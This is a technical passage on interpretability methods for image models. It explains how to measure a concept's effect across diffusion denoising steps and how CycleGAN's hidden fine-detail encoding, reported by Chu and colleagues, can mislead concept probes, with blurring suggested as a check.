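In a diffusion editor, a layer has a different activation $a_t$ at each denoising step $t$, and changing one of them affects every later step. If the analyst adds a small multiple of a vector $v_t$ at each step, the final readout changes at the rate

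$$S=\sum_t \nabla_{a_t} r\cdot v_t$$

where each gradient includes the effects on all later steps. Sensitivities of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 at three steps give a total of 0.7. An analyst who tested only the last step would have concluded that the concept lowers the readout.

The vectors may also need to differ between steps. When Concept Lancet works with the denoiser's scores, it calculates a new direction for each concept at every step. In Schaerf and colleagues' experiments, the skip connections used in the first half of the process determined the foreground's content, and those in the second half determined the background. A readout for the animal's coat might therefore respond most to early steps, and one for the grass to later steps.

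Calculating these gradients through 50 passes takes a lot of memory. It is simpler to generate the picture twice from the same noise, once with the vector added, and compare the readouts. Another option is to apply the readout to the clean picture that the denoiser predicts at a given step, which takes less computation, but later steps can weaken or reverse the change. Editors such as InstructPix2Pix also feed the original photograph into the network at every step, so information from the photograph can bypass an edited activation.

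### Signals too faint to see

CycleGAN's output can also contain information that people do not notice. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The model drew the roof as solid grey on the map, yet restored the dots precisely when it converted the map back into a photograph. The researchers saw similar recovery with nearly every photograph and with other datasets.

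This happens because the cycle-consistency loss requires the photograph to be recoverable from the map, but a realistic map doesn't show roof patterns or the positions of individual trees. The first converter therefore learned to encode these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the restored photographs almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction.

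The same problem could affect a concept test on horses. To turn a zebra back into a brown horse, the reverse converter needs the horse's original colour, which the stripes have covered. A probe might find "brown coat" in the activations, and a neural network used as the readout might respond to a trace of it in the output, even though the concept serves only the return conversion and the zebra would look the same without it.

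Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a photograph and found that the map changed well beyond the tree's location, so a readout from one region could miss part of the signal. When they added the changes for two trees to the same map, the reverse converter drew both, so small changes combined almost linearly. But adding one tree's change to a different map did not reliably produce a tree, which suggests no single direction represents "tree" in the hidden signal.

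Blurring the output slightly before calculating the readout should remove most of this signal, since Chu and colleagues found that the information was mainly in fine detail. If the sensitivity falls sharply after a blur that leaves the stripes clearly visible, the readout was probably responding to something other than the stripes. Blurring works with gradients because it only averages neighbouring pixels. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it is better suited to comparing outputs before and after a finite step.
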